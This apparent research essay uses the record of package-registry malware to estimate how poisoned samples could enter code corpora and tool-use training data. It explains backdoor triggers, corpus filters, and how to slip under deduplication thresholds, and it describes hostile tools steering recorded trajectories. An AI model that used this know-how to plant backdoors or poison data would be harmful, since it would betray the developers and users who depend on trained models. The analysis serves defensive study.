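# What the history of package-registry malware predicts about poisoning code and tool-use training data

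## How package registries, code corpora and tool-use datasets work

A package registry is a public service from which developers download reusable pieces of code, called packages. npm is a registry for JavaScript, and PyPI is one for Python. For about a decade, attackers have used both to spread malicious packages, which are packages, or single versions of packages, that contain code written to harm whoever installs or runs it. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) analyzes 174 malicious packages from real attacks, the oldest from November 2015.

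Language models learn to program largely from public repositories, package documentation and, more recently, records of models using tools. An attacker who can put a file where developers will download it may also be able to put one where someone building a training dataset will copy it. Measurements of registry malware may therefore help predict how easily poisoned samples enter training data and how long they stay there, depending on how closely the route into training data resembles the route into a registry.

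### From upload to takedown

*Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan, Alrawi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four roles: registry operators, maintainers who publish packages, developers who build software with them, and end users of that software. One person can hold several roles. Maintainers need an account to publish, but developers can download packages without one.

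Becoming a maintainer is easy. According to npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages*, a user signs up, fills a directory with code, a README and a metadata file named package.json, and types one command. npm requires either two-factor authentication or an access token set to bypass it. Maintainers can also stage a release, which is published only after a person approves it with a second factor. GitHub, which runs npm, plans to stop bypass tokens from publishing packages directly, starting around January 2027, according to its announcement *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). These controls check who is publishing but don't examine what the package does.

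Registries were slow to check what packages contain. In 2020 Duan and colleagues found little or no review before publication on npm, PyPI or RubyGems, the registry for Ruby. Review is hard because of the volume. GitHub counts over 30,000 packages a day arriving at npm, hundreds of them with malicious code, and Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, reports that PyPI receives more than 900 new projects a day. In July 2026 npm began scanning new packages before anyone can install them, as GitHub describes in *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). The scan typically takes about five minutes, and npm then publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it.

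It is unclear how much malware the pre-publication scan will stop. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but points out that GitHub was already scanning every version after publication, and that the announcement gave no catch rate. Its author expects the scan to catch known patterns but miss packages that have a clean first version and receive a payload three weeks later.

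Installation is mostly automatic. The developer names a package, and a client program (npm or pip) fetches it along with its dependencies and their dependencies, sometimes hundreds of packages. The client unpacks them and builds any that come as source code.

Reports of malware usually come from outside researchers. PyPI asks for an explanation and a link to the offending lines (*Reporting a security issue*). Staff at npm confirm the report, remove the package, put a placeholder under its name and publish an advisory. PyPI has an intermediate step, quarantine, which stops clients from installing the project and its owner from changing it, but lets an administrator restore it. PyPI added this step because administrators' main tool had been complete, practically irreversible removal, and because it had one full-time security employee (*Project Quarantine*, 2024). Between August and the end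 of December 2024, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one, whose owner had broken the rules by obfuscating the code and then fixed it.

A malicious package's exposure window is its detection time, from upload to the first report, plus its response time, from that report to quarantine or removal. The two times are easy to confuse. PyPI (2025) handled 66% of that year's malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, but these figures measure only response time. If nobody reports a package for a year and an administrator then removes it in an hour, its exposure window is a year and an hour.

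Taking down a package removes only the registry's copy. Ohm and colleagues found that the malicious packages they sought had typically been removed from npm and PyPI, so they retrieved what they could from deprecated mirrors, internet archives and research repositories.

### Building a code corpus

A code corpus is a large collection of source files for training language models. Many developers of leading models do not publish how they build their corpora. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe an open corpus, The Stack v2, in enough detail to show what each processing stage does to a file that an attacker has planted.

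A dataset builder first collects files, either by crawling code hosts or by using an archive that has already crawled them. Lozhkov and colleagues used Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that revisits repositories periodically. From the latest crawled state of each GitHub repository, they took only the newest revision of the main branch. This step therefore collects a bad file that was in that revision at the archive's last visit, even if a maintainer deleted it the next day, but excludes one deleted before the visit.

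The builders then filtered the files by licence. About 97% of the repositories had no usable licence label, so they searched the files for licence text. They kept files with a permissive licence or no licence, and excluded commercial and copyleft ones (copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms). An attacker can pass this filter by attaching a permissive licence or leaving the licence out.

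Quality filters mostly check a file's surface features. For most languages, the builders dropped files whose lines averaged more than 100 characters, files whose text was less than a quarter letters, files that looked machine-generated, and files with long stretches of encoded data. The last rule is meant to remove junk, but it would also remove some malware, since attackers often hide payloads in encoded strings. Malware written as a short, tidy, readable file would still pass.

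Deduplication is more interesting. The builders compared files by their runs of five consecutive tokens (roughly, words and symbols). If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of such runs in two files, their similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

and the builders treated files as duplicates at about 0.7, using a fast approximation. From each group of duplicates they kept one file, preferring repositories with more stars and forks. An attacker who uploads the same file a thousand times therefore contributes one file, and one who slightly alters a popular file will probably lose out to the original. But the threshold is not hard to get under. Take a file with 1,000 distinct runs. Changing one token spoils five of them and leaves the similarity at 0.99; changing 36 scattered tokens spoils 180 and brings it down to 820/1,180, or 0.695. Renaming a few variables throughout would often do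 it.

Further steps remove personal information, benchmark questions, malware, and the code of people who opted out. Some registry text also enters the corpus directly, because the builders collected documentation for popular libraries on npm, PyPI and similar services, in some cases from the README on the package's page.

Finally, the builder saves a snapshot, a copy that does not change afterward. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that this makes it possible to identify exactly which data a training run used, even as the sources keep changing. Removing a package from a registry protects people who try to install it later, but a snapshot that already contains the file keeps it until someone edits the dataset or builds a new one.

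### Recording tool use

To train a model as an agent, developers also want examples of whole tasks, which they commonly get from a stronger model. They give the stronger model a task and some working tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command line. It calls a tool, reads the output, and repeats this until it finishes or fails. A program saves the instructions, the tool descriptions, every call and every output as a tool-use trajectory. The developers discard the runs that went badly and train a second model on the rest.

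Many of the tools come from strangers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI models through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. An agent skill is a downloadable bundle of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do. Toucan, a public dataset, contains trajectories from real MCP servers. A stranger's text enters a trajectory through both the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool, and the tool's output. Some developers train only on the model's own steps and use tool output just as context. A hostile tool then causes harm mainly by changing the steps of the stronger model that produces the trajectories, because the second model is trained to imitate those steps.

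Tool-use data also comes from products already in use. Cesarano and Monperrus describe pipelines that log users' requests, the model's answers and its tool calls, then use these logs for fine-tuning. The developer may not have chosen the tools that appear in them.

### Poisoned samples, backdoors and triggers

Suppose a prankster publishes some small, working Python programs. Each has the comment "tide table" near the top and names its loop counters after fish, using `herring` or `cod` where another programmer would write `i`. A model that trains on enough of these files may learn to name counters after fish whenever a prompt contains that comment, and to write ordinary code otherwise.

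Each file is a poisoned sample, a training example that an attacker placed or altered to change what the model learns. The comment is the trigger. The fish behaviour is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the input. If a tester writes 100 prompts with the comment and gets fish in 80 of the answers, the attack success rate is 80%. The attack would have the same structure if the model left out a password check instead of producing fish. Poisoning can also work without a trigger by slightly changing the model's behaviour on all inputs, but ordinary testing is then more likely to reveal it.

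### Code that must run and code that must only be read

Registry malware does nothing until a computer runs it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues, 2023) lists three things an attacker has to do: make the package available, get someone to install it or otherwise engage with it, and get the code to run. *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (2024) sorts attacks by whether the code runs during installation, when a program imports the package, or when a program calls a particular function. GitHub explains that attackers who want their code to run quickly use install scripts, because they don't have to wait for anyone to use the package. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the developer allows them.

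A training sample only has to be read. Training software cuts the file into tokens and adjusts the model to predict them, and it never runs the code. Switching off install scripts makes no difference. (The separation is not perfect: an agent that installs packages while someone records its trajectories can run registry malware like any other user.)

Because of this difference, the registry record applies more in some ways and less in others. It applies less to detection. Duan and colleagues flagged packages that used custom installation steps, sent data from local files to the network, or contacted unexpected servers. The fish programs do none of these things. A poisoned sample that teaches a model to skip a password check wouldn't either, and it would look like an ordinary mistake. Ohm and colleagues observe that malicious and merely vulnerable code can be technically identical, differing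 only in the author's intention.

Registry attackers and dataset poisoners also differ in timing. Registry attackers rely on speed, hoping for many installations before anyone notices, whereas a poisoner needs the file to go unnoticed until a crawler collects it. Exposure windows measured on conspicuous, fast-moving malware therefore probably underestimate how long poisoned samples stay available.

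Most registry malware was written to steal passwords and access keys, not to poison models. If a credential stealer ends up in a code corpus, the model trains on one more example of a credential stealer, which has no designed trigger and probably creates no backdoor. The number of malicious packages shows how easy it is to publish harmful code, but it should not be used as an estimate of the number of poisoned samples.

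### The five links of an attack

For poisoning to work, five things have to happen in order.

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The attacker gets the item onto a registry, code host or tool marketplace | Registry measurements; marketplace scans |
| Collection | The item is still online when a crawler, archive or recording agent visits | Exposure windows; studies of code hosts, mirrors and archives |
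| Filtering | The item passes the licence, quality, duplicate and malware filters | Corpus audits; builders' descriptions of their pipelines |
| Learning | The model picks up the behaviour from the samples that arrive | Controlled experiments |
| Survival | The behaviour outlasts later training | Controlled experiments; audits of deployed models |

Collection depends on the capture probability, the chance that an item is still online at the next visit. If an attacker publishes $N$ samples, the capture probability is $c$, and a share $f$ of the captured samples passes the filters, then on average

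$$N \times c \times f$$

samples reach the model. Learning is then a question about that number: is it enough? The average can mislead, though, because samples from one attacker tend to share a fate. PyPI's administrators usually treat a reported project and all its files as parts of one campaign and remove them together, and deduplication can reduce a whole batch to one file. An attacker may get nearly everything in or almost nothing.

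A sample that misses one snapshot can still get into the next if it stays online, and one that got in early may drop out when the builder remakes the corpus from fresh sources. The registry record is most relevant to publication and collection. It is somewhat relevant to filtering, where corpus builders can borrow the registries' malware scanners, but not to whether a model learns a behaviour or keeps it.

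## What attackers do in package registries

Anyone can publish a package, so an attacker's main problem is getting people to install it. Most attackers either give a new package a misleading name or take over a package that developers already trust.

### Misleading names

The simplest misleading names imitate something popular, for example by misspelling a well-known package's name (typosquatting) or by sounding like an add-on for a well-known tool. *Open Source Malware at the Gate*, by the security company Sonatype, attributes more than 800 packages from 2025 to Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group. Nearly 43% of them had names that referred to common web development tools, such as React and Vite. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* reports dozens more Lazarus packages from that quarter, some with up to 500 downloads a week.

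Dependency confusion exploits the way package managers choose between two packages with the same name. Suppose a company keeps a private package called `acme-billing`, at version 2.3, and an attacker publishes a public `acme-billing` at version 99.0. If the company's build system checks both the public and private sources and takes the highest version, it installs the attacker's package. Sonatype found a campaign of 176 such packages on npm in the second quarter of 2026. They had very high version numbers and collected passwords, access tokens and other secrets from the machines that installed them.

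Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Attackers can also register those names and wait for a developer or an agent to install the packages. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* describes this technique, known as slopsquatting, as emerging but names no attack that used it, so for now it is plausible but unmeasured.

### Takeovers and worms

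An attacker who takes over a trusted package can reach all its users at once. In September 2025 attackers phished Josh Junon, a maintainer of several of the most widely used npm packages, and published malicious updates to them. ReversingLabs' *RL SSCS Report 2026* lists five of npm's top ten packages among those affected. Two of Junon's packages, debug and chalk, are so common that their malicious versions reached roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to figures from the security company Wiz that AWS cites.

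In June 2026, attackers compromised Mastra, an open-source TypeScript project, by adding a dependency called easy-day-js to its packages. They put the malicious code in that dependency, so anyone who installed Mastra also installed the malware. Microsoft attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls Sapphire Sleet (Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea*).

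The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared on npm in September 2025, automates takeovers. It searches a developer's machine for access tokens. According to AWS, when it finds an npm token, it publishes infected updates to the packages that the token can modify. When people install those updates, the worm runs on their machines and repeats the process. A second wave followed in late November.

In May 2026, people claiming to belong to a criminal group called TeamPCP released the worm's source code and invited others to adapt it. One result was ChainDrop, which TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* covered in August 2026. Its operators got into the GitHub account of the maintainer of Keyv and Cacheable, two widely used caching libraries. They pushed malware into the projects' main branches, and new releases followed from those branches. For training data, the main branch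 matters more than the releases because Lozhkov and colleagues collected files for The Stack v2 from main branches.

In September 2026, attackers pushed commits that extracted publishing tokens from MemTensor's release pipeline, then published malicious versions of one package on npm and one on PyPI (The Hacker News, *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI*, 2026). The payload could spread through npm, PyPI and GitHub, but at the time of the report it was unclear whether it had spread beyond MemTensor. The npm package connects an AI agent to a memory service, and the attackers' code passed users' prompts to the malicious program.

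### What malicious packages contain

*Unveiling Malicious Logic* (Ryan, Ifti and colleagues, 2025) labels the harmful statements in 370 malicious PyPI packages, chosen at random from a collection of about 9,500. It identifies 2,962 instances of malicious techniques, about 86% of them in setup.py, a file that Python runs when it installs a package from source. Only 7.1% of the lines examined were malicious, so a code corpus that included these packages in full would gain mostly harmless text.

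The payloads mainly gathered and stole information. Ryan and colleagues labelled 217 instances of code that collected details about the victim's system and 174 of code that sent data out, but only two connections to cryptocurrency mining pools. Sonatype's data from npm and other registries are similar. Singh's *Open source malware surges 140% in Q3 2025* reports shares of 37% for data theft and 38% for droppers, small programs that download further malware.

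Many attackers don't disguise their code. In Sonatype's figures for 2025, 1.6% of malicious packages contained obfuscated code. Excluding spam packages raises the share to no more than about one in ten. Obfuscation was more common in the PyPI sample of 370 packages, where Ryan and colleagues found 296 instances of encoding, encryption or deliberately convoluted computation. At least 74 of the packages used none of these techniques, and the number is probably much higher because some packages used several.

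Attackers also tend to upload the same malware many times. Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues (2023), in *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages*, started with 2,071 malicious JavaScript samples. Keeping one version of each package left 1,505, and keeping one package from each known campaign left 1,408. Removing samples that matched on every measured feature, such as code length and the randomness of strings, left 102, or about one for every 20 uploads. The same steps reduced 273 Python samples to 92. Sonatype similarly traced 341 of Lazarus's packages to 32 originals.

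Some newer malware takes much more care to avoid detection. *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (The Hacker News, December 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Island calls DevGating. One of its packages, mailreader, is a working mail parser with an encrypted payload inside what looks like a configuration file. The code that loads this file is in a second package, confext, from a different account. The decryption key is the name of a module that Python loads along with requests, a very popular library for fetching web pages. A scanner that tests mailreader alone never loads requests, so it can't decrypt the payload, but a developer's program that has already loaded requests can.

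The campaign had been running since September 25, with eight packages in four waves. If one half of a pair is removed, the attacker can pair the other half with a new package. A corpus builder who checks files one at a time would also struggle to recognize either half as malicious.

AWS has seen other attackers split malware across packages, keep the decryption key on a remote server, or check for signs of a real developer's machine before doing anything. In one package, typo-crypto, the malicious code runs only when the input is a hash beginning with 0098273. The hash works much like a backdoor trigger in a model.

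### Why the counts disagree

Sonatype counted more than 454,600 new malicious packages in 2025. ReversingLabs counted 10,819 on npm and says these were nearly 90% of its detections, so its total was about 12,000. Sonatype's count is almost 40 times as large.

Much of the difference comes from a flood of npm packages in late 2025. The tea.xyz project pays open-source developers in cryptocurrency, partly based on how much other packages depend on theirs. Someone automatically generated useless packages that depended on one another and contained a file linking them to a cryptocurrency wallet. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* acknowledges that the packages had no overtly malicious code. The Open Source Security Foundation, which keeps a public list of malicious packages, still gave each one a malware identifier.

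Sonatype calls the flood IndonesianFoods and lists 169,538 packages for it, or 37% of its count for the year. It classes 55.9% of that count as repository abuse, mostly spam and reward farming, and another 27.5% as potentially unwanted applications, such as empty packages and demos. ReversingLabs cannot have counted the flood package by package, because its npm total for the whole year is less than a tenth of Sonatype's figure for the flood alone.

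Even without those two categories, Sonatype's count would be at least 75,000, about six times ReversingLabs' total. The unit of counting may explain some of this gap. TechRadar's headline gives over 1,300 packages for ChainDrop, but the researchers who found it counted 868 packages and 1,381 versions. Sonatype's annual review lists 49 packages for the second wave of Shai-Hulud, while its *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* gives over 2,100.

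Both companies sell protection against malicious packages, and reporting a large number helps them advertise it. But Sonatype's broad definition also makes some sense for its customers, who presumably don't want any of the 150,000 empty packages in their software either.

Counts based on published security reports are much smaller. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) analyzed reports from 2017 to January 2025 in two large databases. Malicious packages accounted for 48.58% of the npm reports (about 4,000) and 13.92% of the PyPI reports (about 540).

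| Source | Period | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | 2025 | Over 454,600 | Malware, spam and unwanted packages on several registries |
| ReversingLabs | 2025 | 10,819 | Malicious packages detected on npm |
| Akhavani and colleagues | 2017 to January 2025 | About 4,000 | npm security reports about malicious packages |
| Ladisa and colleagues | Up to October 2022 | 102 | Distinct JavaScript samples, from 2,071 uploads |

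Trends are no more reliable than totals, because they mostly reflect when somebody ran a publishing script. Sonatype logged 34,319 malicious packages in the third quarter of 2025 (*Open Source Malware Index Q3 2025*) and 394,877 in the fourth. The count fell to 21,764 in the first quarter of 2026, when Sonatype (2026) put the running total at 1,346,867. By the end of June that total had passed 1.8 million, so the second quarter added more than 450,000.

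ReversingLabs counted 1,575 malicious packages on PyPI in 2024 and 891 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025*. ReversingLabs (2026) suggests that security measures such as mandatory two-factor authentication drove attackers to other registries. The timing fits that explanation, but detections could also have fallen because attackers hid their malware better. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Sonatype found 2,155 PyPI packages that stole secrets, more than twice ReversingLabs' count of all PyPI malware for 2025. Either PyPI malware rose sharply in 2026 or the two companies count very different things. The fall in ReversingLabs' count is therefore weak evidence that it has become harder to plant malicious code on PyPI.

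The number of distinct files is more useful than the number of packages for predicting what could reach a training set, because deduplication merges close copies. The flood contained few distinct files.

### Thieves and state-backed groups

The flood shows how little effort it takes to publish packages in bulk. Its script created a package every seven seconds, or about 12,300 a day. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* mentions an earlier investigation that traced roughly 80,000 of the packages to 18 accounts.

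Attackers have found it harder to vary their packages than to publish many of them. AWS found the flood partly through its cloned code and predictable names. But AWS says attackers can now use generative AI to write thousands of lines of coherent, well-commented code around a backdoor, with convincing documentation and a plausible commit history. It doesn't say how often they do this. If the practice becomes common, deduplication will offer less protection.

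Ordinary thieves want credentials and cryptocurrency, usually fast. Google Cloud describes TeamPCP using compromised packages on PyPI, npm and other services between February and May 2026, typically to install credential stealers. Some thieves wait a little before adding malicious code. The publisher of ambar-src, an npm package that Tenable analyzed, uploaded it on February 13, 2026, and released a malicious version three days later. People downloaded the package around 50,000 times before its removal.

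State-backed groups often want money too. AWS attributes the compromises of typo-crypto, debug, chalk and axios to one North Korean group, with medium confidence, and considers it financially motivated. The group prepares for longer than most thieves. It apparently used typo-crypto, which had few downloads, as a testing ground in March 2025. It moved on to the debug and chalk packages six months later, and in March 2026 to axios, which has more than 100 million downloads a week.

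Some state-backed attackers aren't subtle, though. Lazarus mass-produces packages, and the North Korea-linked PolinRider campaign spread malware through more than 7,600 GitHub repositories, as The Hacker News (2026) reports in *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware*.

Package attackers do most of this waiting before the attack. AWS describes attackers who maintain a useful package for weeks or months to gain users' trust, then exploit it with a single malicious release. A dataset poisoner has to wait after the attack, until a developer has trained and released a model and people have started using it. Few thieves would accept that delay when they can sell a stolen password the same day. A group that spent a year working up to axios could probably wait that long, but none of the campaigns described here targeted training data.

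## How long malicious packages stay available

Reported lifetimes of malicious packages range from about an hour to five years, partly because some sources measure only detection time, some measure only response time, and others measure the two combined.

### The early studies

Ohm and colleagues approximated detection time by measuring how long passed between a malicious package's upload and its public disclosure. They collected the names of 469 malicious packages from a vulnerability database, security advisories and research blogs, and obtained the code of 174 (109 from npm, 28 from PyPI and 37 from RubyGems). They took upload dates from Libraries.io, which tracks new releases, and disclosure dates from advisories or incident reports. The median gap was 67 days, but a minority of very long-lived packages pulled the average up to 209. The longest-lived was a version of rpc-websocket, an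 abandoned npm package that an attacker had taken over. It went unreported for 1,216 days.

An advisory can appear after the registry has removed the package, so these figures may slightly overstate detection time. A bigger problem is that the 174 packages aren't independent. Ohm and colleagues sorted 157 of them into 21 clusters of packages that shared malicious code or depended on one another, and one discovery can expose a whole cluster. In December 2018, for example, an attacker uploaded jeilyfish to PyPI. It downloaded a script that stole encryption keys from Windows machines. In late November 2019 a second package appeared, python3-dateutil, which contained no malicious code but referred to jeilyfish. Somebody reported both, and PyPI deleted them after jeilyfish had been available for 366 days and python3-dateutil for 13. Without the second package, jeilyfish might have lasted much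 longer.

Duan and colleagues counted the days each package stayed in its registry, which is closer to the exposure window. Other people had already reported 312 of the 651 packages, and Duan and colleagues found the other 339 by scanning more than a million packages on PyPI, npm and RubyGems. About 20% of the 651 stayed up for over 400 days and had more than 1,000 downloads.

When Duan and colleagues published, the registries had removed 278 of the 339 newly found packages, but npm had removed only 19 of its 41. One still online was rsa-compat, which had over 100,000 downloads and sent details about users' systems to its developer's server. npm had no policy for distinguishing user tracking from theft, so its staff were still investigating. Registries can evidently take a long time to respond when it isn't obvious that a package is malicious. A package that is harmful only because it teaches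 insecure habits would probably raise the same difficulty.

In *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined 861 PyPI packages. Of these, 28% went undetected for more than two months, and one, pyscrapy, went undetected for five years.

The time after discovery is harder to interpret because Guo and colleagues measured it up to the last recorded download, so it doesn't measure response time or the exposure window. For 622 of the 861 packages, it was longer than the time before discovery. It exceeded two months for 40% of them and reached 1,500 days for two. A long interval means that somebody could still get a copy, but not that people kept installing the package throughout, since a single download by an automated program is enough to extend it.

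Mirrors, copies of a registry on other servers, explain part of this. They periodically copy new packages from PyPI, but some mirroring software, such as Bandersnatch, may not remove packages that PyPI has deleted. Guo and colleagues found 1,661 of 2,035 malicious packages (82%) on a mirror at Tsinghua University and 1,362 (67%) on Tencent's. These shares are probably too high for malware in general, because the researchers had searched both mirrors, among other places, for packages that PyPI had already deleted. But they also searched Alibaba's mirror and found only five. How long dataset builders can still get a deleted package may therefore depend heavily on where they download from.

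About half the packages in Ohm and colleagues' sample went unreported for two months or more, so Guo and colleagues' 28% suggests that detection had become faster. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the samples differ. Ohm and colleagues' packages came mostly from npm, and their PyPI packages had the longest average lifetime of any registry's.

### Hours on PyPI

PyPI now responds to malware reports quickly. According to PyPI, its administrators processed more than 2,000 reports in 2025. They handled 92% within a day, about the same share as the year before, and the slowest took four days. In *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of his first year in that job at PyPI, Mike Fiedler reports that administrators had resolved over 90% of issues within 24 hours since August 2023.

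Fiedler also charted the time from a project's creation to the report, and from the report to the project's removal, for reports in 2024 that led to a removal. The total fell over the year from months and days to hours and minutes. Administrators were already resolving nearly all reports within a day, so most of the fall must have come from faster detection.

This is encouraging, but the chart leaves out nights and weekends, when PyPI had nobody on duty. Much of the year's data also came from two campaigns, in March and June, which each produced about 500 of the roughly 1,400 reports in the new reporting system. Once researchers recognize a campaign, they can find its other packages quickly, so a large campaign can lower the average without making an unfamiliar package easier to find. Detection also depended on very few people. Three of the 76 reporters had each submitted more than 200 reports.

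PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in early 2026 gives the detection time, response time and total exposure for each. Attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of litellm, a popular package for calling language models. The first report arrived after 1 hour 19 minutes, and administrators quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later, for a total exposure of 2 hours 32 minutes (the one-minute difference is due to rounding). In the similar attack on telnyx, detection took 1 hour 45 minutes and response 1 hour 57 minutes, for a total of 3 hours 42 minutes.

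The response to telnyx was slower even though it was automatic. PyPI quarantines a package without waiting for an administrator when reports from trusted reporters carry enough weight, and enough reports presumably took a while to arrive.

The malicious litellm versions were available for only two and a half hours but were downloaded over 119,000 times. People and automated systems normally install litellm about 1,700 times a minute, and PyPI estimates that 40–50% of those installations fetch the newest version. Waiting even one day before installing new releases would have protected them. The attack was successful for a thief, but it would have been a poor way to poison training data, because a crawler that visits once every 30 days has about one chance in 280 of arriving during such a short period, however many people download the package.

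The litellm case is also weak evidence of whether detection has improved, because malware could be removed quickly from popular packages even in 2019. Duan and colleagues describe an attack on rest-client, a Ruby package whose versions had 114 million downloads in total. The attacker uploaded the malicious release in August 2019, and it was removed before the end of the month. PyPI notes that most of its malware arrives as new packages rather than updates to established ones, so litellm and telnyx aren't typical cases.

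### The long tail on npm

For npm, the recent evidence comes mostly from individual campaigns. One of the longest is MALFEX, which targets Windows computers. The attacker published the first package on August 6, 2023, but the security companies Checkmarx and CloudSEK didn't document the campaign until more than three years later. By then it included eight packages under five account names. The packages had been downloaded 40,767 times in total (The Hacker News, *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer*, 2026).

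Packages from the campaign's last few weeks stayed online for much less than three years, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026). On September 26, 2026, the attacker published three packages. The first, cdn-img-fetch, downloaded an image with an encrypted program inside. The second, img-to-native, decrypted the program, and the third, native-runner, ran it. npm removed img-to-native and native-runner two days later but left cdn-img-fetch online for another ten days.

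The attacker took advantage of that. On September 30, the day Ahmed (2026) covered CloudSEK's findings in *MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data*, the attacker published replacements for both missing packages. The new runner, runhelper, took its payload from a file belonging to cdn-img-fetch. About 13 hours after its publication, runhelper disappeared from npm. Six hours later the attacker published imgdecode, which needed no other package. Its nine lines of JavaScript load a compiled Windows file that contains the malicious logic. It was still on npm on October 17, with 979 downloads.

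npm had started scanning packages before publication that July, so the September packages apparently got past the scan.

Quick replacement matters for poisoning because a poisoner doesn't need any particular package to survive. If each package lasts two days and the attacker takes two days to replace it, a crawler arriving at a random moment finds one online half the time, despite the short exposure windows.

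Other npm malware from 2026 lasted from about an hour to about three months. CloudSEK documented a campaign that put forty packages on npm within eight minutes on August 16. All of them were offline by 04:12 that morning, before CloudSEK had catalogued them. The malicious program they delivered was still available on GitHub the following evening.

The npm package indexed-btree, which imitated a legitimate package for sorting data, is at the other extreme. Its loader ran when a program added an item to the data structure, so it didn't need the install scripts that npm had recently switched off. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) dates the upload to June 18. The report came out on September 22, after npm had stopped offering the package, so it was online for at most 96 days. It accumulated millions of downloads in that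 time.

| Item, 2026 | Registry | Time online | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty packages documented by CloudSEK | npm | About 84 minutes | Not given |
| litellm, malicious versions | PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
| telnyx, malicious versions | PyPI | 3 hours 42 minutes | Not given |
| img-to-native and native-runner (MALFEX) | npm | About 2 days | Not given |
| imgbundle (MALFEX), replacing img-to-native | npm | About 8 days | Not given |
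| cdn-img-fetch (MALFEX) | npm | About 12 days | Not given |
| imgdecode (MALFEX) | npm | Over 16 days, still online on October 17 | 979 |
| indexed-btree | npm | At most 96 days | Millions |

The table includes only cases that made the news, so it can't show what is typical on npm. But removal there can take days even after a campaign becomes public. When Socket, another security company, published its findings on a North Korean campaign in 2025, 27 of the 67 packages were also still online.

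### The packages nobody has found

Researchers can measure how long a malicious package went undetected only after someone finds it. Every average in this literature therefore leaves out the packages that are still hidden, including those that will turn out to have lasted longest.

The effect is strongest for recent uploads. Let $D$ be a package's detection time, and suppose the attacker uploaded the package $w$ days before the researchers stopped collecting data. The package is in their sample only if $D \le w$, so the average they calculate for packages of that age is

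$$E[D \mid D \le w] \le E[D].$$

Suppose detection takes 209 days on average and people are equally likely to find an undetected malicious package on any given day. Researchers who look at malicious packages published exactly 60 days ago will know about only a quarter of them, and those will have taken an average of 29 days to detect. Someone comparing this with an older study might conclude that detection had become seven times faster when nothing had changed.

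Real detection times vary more than this simple model assumes, but the bias still makes the improvement since 2020 look larger than it is. It may also help explain why Guo and colleagues found a package that had been hidden for five years, when the maximum in Ohm and colleagues' sample was a little over three, since malware on PyPI had had more time to go undetected by 2023.

A smaller bias works in the opposite direction. To study a deleted package's code, researchers have to find a surviving copy, and a mirror that updates at intervals is more likely to have copied a package that was online for months than one online for an hour. Ohm and colleagues obtained only 29% of the malicious npm packages they had identified, compared with 90% on RubyGems, so their npm sample probably overrepresents long-lived packages relative to all the npm malware known at the time.

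How much malware is still hidden? Duan and colleagues' scan offers a rough answer for 2019, because it searched whole registries instead of waiting for complaints:

| Registry | Malicious packages already reported | New ones found by the scan |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 67 | 7 |
| npm | 230 | 41 |
| RubyGems | 15 | 291 |

The scan increased the known total by about a tenth on PyPI and multiplied it by 20 on RubyGems. Ohm and colleagues had found that malware tended to be discovered sooner on RubyGems than on npm or PyPI, but that is much less impressive if the community had noticed only a small fraction of the malware on RubyGems. A registry's measured malware lifetimes can be short simply because people find only the obvious cases.

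The scan's count may include packages that aren't malware. The registries hadn't confirmed all the new finds, and about three quarters of the information-stealing packages in the full sample took only things like usernames and IP addresses, which some people would call tracking. The scan presumably also missed some malware, since Duan and colleagues acknowledge that malware could easily evade their tools.

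Better scanners would shorten detection times, but the ones Guo and colleagues tested in 2023 performed badly even on known malware. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, missed 54% of the malicious packages. Bandit4Mal, which searches Python code for suspicious patterns, flagged 86% of the harmless packages, so a registry that relied on it would have to review most of its legitimate packages by hand.

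Advisories have gaps too. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that advisories did not cover some of the MALFEX threats. A study that draws its sample from advisories, as Ohm and colleagues largely did, would miss such packages even after they were discovered. PyPI's response statistics can't fill the gap because they cover only reported packages.

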